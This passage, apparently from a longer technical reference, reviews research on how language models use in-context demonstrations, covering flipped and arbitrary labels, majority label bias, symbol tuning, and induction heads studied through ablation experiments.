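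Part of the large effect on hate speech may be majority label bias. Suppose 14 of 16 demonstrations are harmless and labelled "neutral". Flipping every label produces 14 demonstrations labelled "hate", which can push a model towards "hate" even if it ignores which label goes with which input. Yoo and colleagues checked this by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for datasets with uneven label distributions. Sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and 0.308 for GPT-J. Contextual calibration also reduced sensitivity and generally improved accuracy.

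### Random labels and confidence

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured the probability that models gave to the correct label, because accuracy can hide changes in a model's probabilities. The paper tested Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights on nine classification tasks.

They also filled the prompt with as many demonstrations as it could hold. A transformer predicts every token in a prompt from the tokens before it, so a single run also gives the model's prediction for the label of each demonstration. The prediction for the tenth label, for example, shows how the model does with nine demonstrations, without a separate run.

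When a model did better than guessing with correct labels, replacing them with random ones almost always made its probabilities significantly worse. On SST-2, the average log-likelihood of the correct label fell by 0.51 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, which is like multiplying a typical probability by 0.6. A correct label with a probability of 0.90 would drop to 0.54, and the model would still choose it. Among the Falcon models, only the 40-billion-weight base model showed a sizeable drop in accuracy on SST-2, although the probabilities got worse for all of them. Accuracy fell more often in the Llama models, sometimes almost to the level of guessing.

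Kossen and colleagues suggest why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. The earlier experiments didn't measure probabilities, used only 16 demonstrations even though the damage grows with longer prompts, and included only one model with more than 20 billion weights, GPT-3. The models may also have already been close to guessing on some tasks.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) found the effect in accuracy too, in seven much smaller recent models with about a billion weights each. On tasks that require understanding a passage, such as sentiment analysis, all seven did noticeably worse as the share of correct labels fell. When only a quarter of the labels or none were correct, the models did worse with demonstrations than without them. The small losses that Min and colleagues reported therefore may not generalize to other models or datasets.

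### Unrelated labels

Wrong labels may reduce a model's accuracy even if the model can't learn an unfamiliar mapping from inputs to labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google studied this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, which tested GPT-3, two later families of OpenAI models, and Google's PaLM. They replaced the labels in seven classification tasks with words such as "foo" and "bar", keeping the pairing consistent. To classify film reviews, a model had to infer from the demonstrations that "foo" meant negative and "bar" meant positive. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class.

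Replacing the natural labels with unrelated ones lowered the accuracy of larger models only slightly but reduced that of small models far more. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's accuracy stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion weights and was well above it with 540 billion. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored more than 80% on the same task, while two earlier models in its family scored no better than chance.

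Some tasks did not need such large models. On sentiment, subjectivity and question classification, even small models did better than chance with unrelated labels. More recent small models, such as those Gao and Gao studied, can also do this.

In a smaller experiment, Yoo and colleagues had similarly found that consistent but unrelated labels gave better accuracy than real label words paired with inputs at random. Numbers and letters worked better than random words, possibly because random words have misleading associations.

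### Task recognition and task learning

A model can use demonstrations to recognise a task it knows from training, or to learn a mapping it doesn't know. Pan, Gao and colleagues call these task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). A model that only recognises tasks could see some film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", infer that the task is sentiment analysis, and answer from its semantic prior without needing to know which review had which label.

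They tried to measure the two abilities separately on 16 classification datasets, with models from 350 million to 175 billion weights:

- Random labels with a natural template were meant to measure task recognition, because the pairing of inputs and labels carries no useful information.
- Numbers, letters or symbols as labels, with a template that didn't describe the task, were meant to measure task learning.
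- Correct labels with a natural template allowed both.

Even abstract labels can have associations. Pan and colleagues noticed that models associated "0" with negative sentiment. They therefore drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every query, so that such associations would cancel out on average.

With random labels, accuracy changed little with the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 already scored about 10 points above guessing. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large models improved steadily as they got more. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT, a model with 66 billion weights, did as well with abstract labels as with correct natural ones. The largest Llama model also improved, but it still did better with correct natural labels. Improvement was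 slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

These results fit the idea that small models mostly recognise tasks and larger ones can also learn mappings. But the random-label condition doesn't measure recognition alone, because a model that learns from its demonstrations will also learn from the wrong ones. A large model could recognise tasks better than a small one and still score the same because the wrong labels harm it more. The comparison between abstract and natural labels also changes the template, not just the labels.

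The name "task learning" may also be misleading, because a model that labels good reviews "1" and bad ones "0" may only have learned new names for classes it already knew. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of task recognition. A better test needs a distinction that can't have appeared in the model's training data.

Kossen and colleagues built a task from private messages between two of the paper's authors. The prompt showed messages labeled with their senders, and the model had to predict who wrote the next one. The model might have learned the general task of identifying an author in training, but because the messages were private, it couldn't have learned how these two people wrote. All the models except the small instruction-tuned Falcon did better than guessing, and Llama 2 improved with more demonstrations. This is good evidence against the strict claim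 that models never learn an input-label mapping from a prompt, although it involves only one task and one pair of writers.

### Flipped labels in the original experiments

Flipped labels make the demonstrations contradict the semantic prior. Researchers score the results in two opposite ways, which makes the literature easy to misread. Some compare the model's answers with the original labels, so a low score means that the model followed the demonstrations. Others compare them with the flipped labels, so a high score means the same thing. If there are only two labels and every answer is one of them, the two scores add up to 100%.

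Wei and colleagues kept the original label words but flipped a growing share of the labels in six two-class tasks, then checked whether accuracy fell below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. Reversing all its usual answers would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%. The model gave the flipped label for 77.5% of queries, so it followed the new mapping most of the time, but less reliably than the familiar one.

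The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, even when every label was flipped. This result is ambiguous because a model can score 50% by guessing, by always giving the same label, or by following the flipped mapping on half of the queries. But the drop shows that the demonstrations affected the answers, since a model that relied entirely on its semantic prior would have kept its original accuracy.

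Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a semantic prior emerges as models grow. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weak, because the sizes of the newer ones weren't public. The paper also counts the largest GPT-3 as a "small" model, despite its 175 billion weights, because it behaved like one, which makes the argument partly circular. The PaLM models are better evidence, since they had the same training and differed only in size.

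Instruction tuning also changed how the models responded to labels. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell to as little as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, did not fall clearly below 50% at any size. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, however, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. Wei and colleagues therefore concluded that instruction tuning mainly strengthens the semantic prior. But text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, followed flipped labels better than any PaLM model did, so this isn't true of all such training.

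### Does the semantic prior ever wear off?

Kossen and colleagues found that large Llama and Falcon models predicted flipped labels significantly better than guessing, but less confidently than correct labels, even when demonstrations filled the whole prompt. The gap had stopped closing by then, so they concluded that preferences from training have a lasting effect. An ideal statistical method, by contrast, should eventually overcome any prior if given enough demonstrations.

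Uncertainty here is the entropy of the label probabilities. On SST-2, entropy was 0.52 higher with flipped labels for the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.17 higher for the largest. On AG News, which has four topics, the gap was 0.75 for the smallest and 1.00 for the largest. Increasing model size therefore didn't reliably remove the influence of the prior.

Labels such as "A" and "B" served as a control. The models learned them more slowly than correct labels but faster than flipped ones, and equally well whichever letter stood for "positive". This would be expected if flipped labels are hard to learn because of what the words mean.

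Wei and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues use different standards for whether a model overrides its prior, so their results conflict less than Kossen and colleagues suggest. Wei and colleagues require the model to give the flipped label more than half of the time. Kossen and colleagues require it to eventually predict flipped labels as well as it predicts correct ones. A model can meet the first standard and fail the second, as text-davinci-002 probably did. The results do conflict for small models. Wei and colleagues said that these models do not change their predictions when the labels are flipped, but Kossen and colleagues found that they often do.

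### Flipped labels in recent small models

Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion, that demonstrations cannot override the meaning of label words in models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for each of the eight models on each of the eight tasks tested.

That rate is zero by definition. It counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped label. Let *y* be the true label and *φ*(*y*) the label that replaces it in the demonstrations. A prediction could match both only if

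$$y = \varphi(y)$$

and flipping never leaves a label unchanged. If a review is positive and the flipped label is "NEG", no single answer can be both "POS" and "NEG". A model that followed the flipped mapping perfectly would also have an override rate of zero, as would a model that ignored it completely.

The accuracies in the paper's appendix are more useful. Krishna Kumar scored the answers against the original labels, so the lower the figure, the more the model followed the flipped ones. With eight flipped demonstrations, the results on the five two-label tasks were:

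| Model | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | MRPC (paraphrases) | QQP (duplicate questions) | ETHOS (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 37.4% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 60.1% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.4% | 48.4% | 44.7% | 71.6% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55.8% | 52.0% | 34.8% | 65.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.9% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 77.1% | 56.2% |
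| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.1% | 65.9% | 69.9% | 68.0% | 36.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 66.9% | 59.2% | 49.5% | 55.3% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 81.6% | 81.1% | 59.3% | 74.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.0% | 57.4% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 43.1% |

Thirteen of the 40 figures are below 50%, where Wei and colleagues would say a model had begun to override its prior. One is misleading, because Llama-3.2-3B scored only 42.9% on MRPC even with correct labels. Several others are close to 50%. But the base Llama's score on SST-2 fell from 91.9% with correct labels to 37.4% with flipped ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models can't follow a reversed mapping.

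More demonstrations might have produced more reversals. The same model scored 83.4% with two flipped demonstrations, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. The experiment stopped at eight, while Wei and colleagues had used 32. Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which a model could follow only by ignoring the flipped labels. The base Llama followed the flipped labels more than its instruction-tuned version did on four of the five tasks, consistent with the earlier comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

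(The paper also reports that Wei and colleagues had found GPT-3 able to flip labels. They had found that it couldn't.)

The evidence for a rigid prior is better on tasks with three or four labels, where Krishna Kumar moved each label one place along in a cycle. For news articles, "World" became "Sports" and "Sports" became "Business", for example. With eight such demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true topic for 43.9% of articles and the shifted label for only 20.8%. The remaining 35.3% of its answers matched neither. The demonstrations clearly disrupted the model's usual classification without teaching it the new one. Across all eight models, accuracy on the true labels ranged from 38.0% to 69.9% for news and from 37.1% to 72.5% on the two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another.

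Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about flipped labels after testing seven models. Three were transformers, two were hybrids, and two were state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text instead of using attention. For 16 datasets, they consistently replaced each correct answer with a wrong one and counted the replacements as correct when scoring the models. All seven did better with demonstrations than without, and transformers gained most as the number of demonstrations increased.

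However, a model can improve on its zero-shot score in this test without learning the flipped mapping. A model that is 75% accurate without demonstrations on a two-label task scores 25% when the labels are flipped. If flipped demonstrations only make it guess at random, its score rises to 50%. This could explain why two of the models, Mamba2 and Zamba2, gained almost nothing from correct demonstrations but did gain from flipped ones. Majority label bias could also contribute, because flipping the labels in an uneven dataset changes which label is most frequent in the prompt.

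The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The share of answers that match the flipped labels shows whether a model learned the flipped mapping; neither an override rate of zero nor a gain over zero-shot does. In the models Krishna Kumar tested, this share varied greatly with the model, the task and the number of demonstrations.

### When the mapping changes within a prompt

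A prompt can also contain two conflicting mappings. Kossen and colleagues gave models correctly labelled demonstrations followed by an equal number with flipped labels. They also tried the reverse order and alternating between the two. By the end of each version, the model had seen equal numbers of correct and flipped demonstrations, so its predictions should have been the same in all three if it gave every demonstration equal weight.

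For almost every model and task that Kossen and colleagues examined, predictions differed depending on whether the correct labels came before or after the flipped ones. The models leaned towards whichever mapping came second, and they began to adjust as soon as the mapping changed.

The effect resembles recency bias, except that the models tended to follow the latest rule connecting inputs to labels rather than repeat the latest label. Correcting a labelling mistake halfway through a list of examples may therefore help, at least with models like these, but the earlier examples will still influence the predictions if they stay in the prompt.

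### Training models to use the labels

How much a model relies on the labels depends partly on what its training rewarded. Min and colleagues tested MetaICL, a model that had received extra training on prompts with demonstrations from many datasets. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than they did for the other models tested. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra training encouraged MetaICL to use simpler clues, such as the format and the label space, and to ignore the mapping from inputs to labels.

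Symbol tuning tries to remove the clues that instructions and natural labels give about a task. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, with no instructions and with arbitrary symbols in place of the natural labels. They drew the symbols from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. A model that saw a few reviews labelled "foo" and "bar" could work out the right label for a new review only by comparing the earlier reviews with their labels.

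The researchers tested the models on 11 other datasets with four demonstrations per class. Random guessing would score 42.4% on average. The table gives accuracy before and after symbol tuning:

| Model | Natural labels and instructions | Unrelated labels and instructions | Unrelated labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, 8 billion weights | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
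| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

After symbol tuning, the smallest model did better with unrelated labels than the middle-sized model had before tuning. But the smallest model lost 6.3 points on ordinary prompts, perhaps because the tuning had weakened useful prior knowledge. The larger models improved in every condition.

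Symbol tuning also helped models follow flipped labels, although none of the training prompts contained any. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the flipped label. Before symbol tuning, all three models scored far below guessing because they kept to the usual meaning of the words. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the smallest model, 33.7 for the middle one and 34.0 for the largest, which brought the average only to about the level of guessing. But on a few datasets, including one of subjective and objective sentences, the models followed the flipped labels much more often than not.

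Training on the flipped task itself works better. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used a puzzle in which a model reads a series of steps and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. They swapped "Yes" and "No" throughout, so the model had to solve the puzzle and give the opposite answer. Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights did very poorly with demonstrations alone. It did much better after training on the flipped examples, especially when each training prompt also contained demonstrations. Unlike symbol tuning, this requires new training for every task.

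Telling the model that the labels are flipped has had mixed success. Kossen and colleagues added an instruction to prompts with flipped demonstrations, which helped at first but made no difference once there were enough demonstrations. Bornschein and colleagues warned the model in both training and testing that all answers were reversed, which improved accuracy considerably.

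## Copying from earlier examples

A model could answer a query by finding a demonstration that resembles it and repeating that demonstration's label. Some attention heads, called induction heads, do something like this. Researchers disagree about how much of in-context learning these heads explain.

### The induction-head algorithm

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "B" came after "A" earlier and "A" has just appeared again, the head makes "B" more likely to come next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer. In the sequence "A B C A", the two heads work as follows:

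1. At each position, the first head records which token came just before. Position 2 holds "B" and now also carries the information "preceded by A".
2. At position 4, the current token is "A". The second head searches for an earlier position marked "preceded by A" and finds position 2.
3. The second head copies the token at position 2, which is "B", and raises its logit.

The second head, the induction head, needs the first head's record to find position 2, because "B" alone doesn't indicate what came before it. A standard transformer therefore needs at least two layers to run this algorithm. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

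Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in very small models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined them by their behaviour, which made it possible to look for them in larger ones. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Many later studies measure only prefix matching. For *s* random tokens followed by the same tokens again, a head's score is

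$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $a_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention from the *i*-th token of the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1.

### Literal copying and matching by similarity

Literal copying can't classify a review the model hasn't seen. In the sentiment prompt from the start of this reference, "Sentiment:" appears twice before the query, followed once by "Negative" and once by "Positive". A literal induction head at the final "Sentiment:" would promote both labels, with no basis for favoring either. This helps the model answer with a label word, but not choose the right one. Matching a longer stretch of text doesn't help either, because the query's "Amazing" appears in neither demonstration.

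To choose "Positive", a head has to treat "Amazing" as similar to "Beautiful film". Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models can match by similarity. They tested one head in a model with 13 billion weights on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type, out of four types. The head also passed the test on random tokens.

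Literal copying and copying by meaning can also rely on different heads. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, gave models with about 7 to 8 billion weights a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which repeated or translated the first. With the heads that copied single tokens disabled, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. When asked to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased instead. Disabling the heads that copied whole words damaged translation but not literal copying. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

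Order matters for literal copying, and the attention heads that do this copying also seem to help models recall lists in sequence. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models demonstrations of this recall task and found that disabling heads with high induction scores reduced performance more than disabling randomly chosen heads.

### The weak and strong claims

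Olsson and colleagues made two claims. The weak one is that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. The strong one is that they account for most of it. They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and knowledge of the mechanism |
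| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

The causal evidence came mainly from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this test on their large models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies mostly on timing for its evidence about large models. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, induction heads appeared abruptly and the models became much better at using context. Models with a single layer showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough to form an induction head, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. But the timing can't rule out a common cause, because models may learn at this point to combine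 the work of different layers, which would make other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues also compared the model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text, which is different from measuring the benefit of demonstrations. Loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability, so the difference shows how much the additional context helps. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during the abrupt change. At 0.4, the typical probability given to the actual token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

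Much of this improvement may be literal copying, because ordinary text repeats itself. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with 1 billion weights without rewarding it for predicting tokens that an induction head could have copied, which made up 31.7% of the training text. After 5,000 steps, the model continued a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A model trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random scored 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the drop.

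The model trained not to copy never showed the sudden improvement in the loss measure. But when Şahin and colleagues restricted the measure to tokens that literal copying couldn't predict, the normally trained model didn't show it either, and the two models didn't differ significantly. The timing evidence therefore supports a link between induction heads and copying more than a link to in-context learning in general.

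### Disabling induction heads in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether larger models need induction heads to benefit from demonstrations. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama) or 3% with their averages. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

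Some tasks used letter patterns. In one, sequences such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and random sequences had the label "Bar". In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The demonstrations avoided reusing the query's words, so literal copying couldn't solve the task. Llama's accuracy with ten demonstrations was:

| Task | Nothing disabled | 1% induction heads | 1% random heads | 3% induction heads | 3% random heads |
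|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Nested letters (such as "X B V B X") | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. InternLM2 was more robust, still scoring 72.5% on repeated letters and 89.1% on word pairs with 3% of its induction heads disabled.

Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary language tasks and measured the benefit of ten demonstrations over none. Disabling 1% of Llama's induction heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% for classifying sentences as subjective or objective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2 the reduction was 113%, so the model did slightly worse with demonstrations than without them. For hate speech detection, disabling induction heads had no more effect than disabling random ones. But the model depended more on its demonstrations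 when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar" instead of familiar words. Disabling 1% of induction heads then lowered accuracy by about 20 points on all three tasks that Llama could do, including hate speech detection.

A further test left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Blocking 1% of heads in this way lowered Llama's accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3%, nearly as low as disabling them completely. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads work mainly by induction. However, every label follows a colon, so at the end of the prompt the block also prevented the heads from attending to any label. The result therefore doesn't show whether the heads selected the label of a similar example or collected all the labels.

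These ablations are good evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in models of this size, but they can't rule out other mechanisms. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights performed at chance on artificial sequences when all their induction heads were disabled, while a model with 3 billion weights still did better than chance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that disabling function-vector heads, which the next section covers, harmed performance with demonstrations more than disabling induction heads did.

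### Training models to copy more

If induction heads drive in-context learning, training that strengthens them should improve in-context learning. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. They mixed sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into the training text. Other versions used reversed copies, or a mix of exact and reversed copies. The artificial sequences were most frequent at the start of training and gradually disappeared. All models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation.

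The extra copying practice did not consistently help. On 14 standard benchmarks, the largest models averaged 24.2% with natural text only and 24.3% with the best mixture. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the mixtures did about as well as natural text at the two smaller model sizes and clearly worse at the largest.

Sabry and Belz conclude that the mixtures reliably increased induction activity without improving in-context learning. Their measurements support this for the two smaller sizes, where the models trained on mixtures had slightly more induction heads, and had them in earlier layers. In the largest size, however, the model trained on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads, and 12 of the heads examined had a positive induction score, compared with 6 for the best mixture. That model also did better on the simple tasks, as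 we would expect if induction heads help.

The mixtures also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which could have cancelled out a benefit from copying. Disabling the top induction heads still lowered the largest models' scores on the simple tasks, by 19.5% after natural training and 14.5% after practice with exact copies, compared with 4.0% and 2.6% for random heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copying practice created more heads that could replace one another. The ablation results are noisy, though. Disabling random heads in the smallest naturally trained model raised its score by 17%.

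In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found a closer link in models with 14 to 160 million weights. They estimated which training samples did most to strengthen induction heads. Many were repetitive text such as XML and LaTeX. Removing these samples made the heads form later and weakened in-context learning, while duplicating them had the opposite effects. Removing or duplicating random samples made little difference. But Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much loss fell over the course of a text, which mostly reflects copying. Repetitive text could also improve this measure through mechanisms other than the heads they targeted.

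### What the model stores at the labels

To match a query to similar demonstrations, the model needs a summary of each demonstration at a position it can read from when processing the query. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that the label positions hold this summary. In the sentiment prompt, early layers can add information about "Subpar acting" to the state at "Negative". At the end of the prompt, later layers can then read both the label and the kind of review it belongs to from that state.

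Wang and colleagues tested the early part of this process in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J by preventing the labels from attending to any earlier text. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking it for random words instead of labels, made almost no difference.

The evidence for the later part is a correlation. In later layers, how much attention the final position gave to each label predicted the model's answer with a score of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits the idea that attending to a label makes the model more likely to choose it, but the attention could also reflect an answer the model had already computed.

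A separate experiment removed the demonstrations and kept only the internal states from some of their positions. The table shows average accuracy on four classification tasks:

| What the model received with the query | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| States at the labels and template words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| States at the template words and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
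| Labels and template words as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |

The models did much better with the states at the labels and template words than with the same words as plain text, so the states must have contained information from the reviews. With the labels but not the template words, the models tended to predict common words such as "the". This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that template positions also store information about the demonstrations.

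Wang and colleagues also multiplied the attention to each label by a learned constant. With one demonstration per class, this raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, and its accuracy on SST-2 from 61.3% to 90.1%. They took this as further evidence that label positions are important. But the constants don't depend on the query, so the method may work partly as calibration does. Training the constants also required four extra labelled examples per class.

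### Late heads that copy false labels

Copying is easier to see when the labels are wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) compared demonstrations with correct and flipped labels across 14 datasets and 11 models. They read off a prediction after every layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the state at that point.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and flipped labels, but the two accuracies diverged sharply at roughly the same depth on nearly every dataset. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they diverged between layers 13 and 14. With flipped labels, GPT-J's prediction after layer 16 was more accurate than its final answer on all but one dataset.

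To find out which components were responsible, Halawi and colleagues disabled either all the later layers or only their attention heads. Average accuracy against the true labels, after calibration, was:

| Model | Flipped labels, full model | Flipped, late layers disabled | Flipped, only late heads disabled | Correct labels, full model | Correct, late layers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
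| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

In GPT-J, disabling the late heads worked as well as disabling the late layers completely. Disabling only the late feed-forward networks raised accuracy by just half a point. Liu's patching experiment on repeated labels also suggested that attention was responsible. The effect was weaker in GPT2-XL and too small to distinguish from chance in GPT-NeoX, where the standard errors were about 1.5 points.

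Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads that copied false labels. They used an artificial task in which the model sorted objects into plants, sports and animals. When earlier examples falsely labelled vegetables such as "tomato" and "garlic" as "sport" and the query was "beet", some heads attended to those false labels and made "sport" a more likely answer. Disabling the five strongest of these heads, about 1% of GPT-J's total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and flipped demonstrations, averaged over the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct demonstrations hardly changed. The heads chosen on the artificial task therefore also accounted for part of the gap on real tasks.

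The middle layers held the right answer only some of the time. Even without its late layers, GPT-J scored 47.7% with flipped labels, far below its 65.5% with correct ones. The right answers also seem to have depended on the semantic prior. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2, the middle layers no longer did better than guessing.

### Copying the position of a word in a pattern

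Sometimes the demonstrations share only a pattern with the answer, and no words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two demonstrations of a pattern and an incomplete third, such as "cup tree cup", "road moon road" and "leaf salt". The next word should be "leaf". A literal induction head can't find it, because "salt" hasn't appeared before. The model was right 95% of the time.

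Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of heads:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each demonstration. At the second "cup", they record that the word has the same role as the first word, whatever the word is.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back at the ends of the demonstrations and predict that a word with this role should come next.
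3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with this role in the unfinished example and promote "leaf".

Yang and colleagues identified the heads using activation patching between prompts that followed different patterns, "A B A" and "A B B", but ended each demonstration with the same words. Transferring the activations of the early and middle groups made the model more likely to complete the other pattern. When they disabled the most important heads in any group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to almost zero. When they disabled a control group of less important heads in the same layers, the probability fell that far only after nearly all the heads were disabled.

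The symbolic induction heads were mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the correlation between scores for the two types was only 0.13, while the correlation between symbolic induction and function-vector scores was 0.82. The evidence covers a single model and two simple patterns, and the symbolic heads also retained some information about the particular words. But it shows that a head can use an induction-like rule without passing the usual test for an induction head. Experiments that disable only the heads with high prefix-matching scores may therefore underestimate the role of copying in a broader sense.

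### What copying predicts

In its simplest form, copying by similarity is a weighted vote. Each demonstration votes for its own label, and demonstrations more similar to the query have more weight:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of demonstration *i* and $y_i$ is its label. Suppose that for the query "Amazing", each positive review has a weight of 3 and each negative review a weight of 1:

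| Demonstrations | Score for "Positive" | Score for "Negative" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive and one negative review | 3 | 1 | Positive |
| One positive and four negative reviews | 3 | 4 | Negative |
| One of each, with flipped labels | 1 | 3 | Negative |
| Two of each, with one of each pair mislabelled | 4 | 4 | Undecided |

The second row shows majority label bias. Four weak matches outvote one good match, so the bias can arise even when the head correctly identifies which reviews are similar. If every demonstration has the same label, that label gets all the votes, as in Liu's experiments with eight "cat" labels. But the vote can't explain why Guo and Yuan's models nearly always answered "circle" when both labels were equally frequent.

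Copying can occur with or without recency bias, because the vote favours recent labels only if later demonstrations get more weight. Attention heads could add this weight by favouring nearby text, but the heads that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B work against the most recent label.

A model that only copied would follow flipped labels as readily as correct ones. Models do follow flipped labels to some extent, and Halawi and colleagues' ablations suggest that copying is partly responsible. But Kossen and colleagues found a lasting gap between correct and flipped labels, which suggests that the semantic prior also contributes to the answer. The prior could also explain why random labels often do little damage, even though a vote among them would be undecided on average.

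For an unseen input, the accuracy of the vote depends on the weights. The model must already represent "Amazing" and "Beautiful film" as similar, which it learned to do in training. Copying explains how a label gets from a demonstration to the answer, but the model does most of the classification before the copying step.

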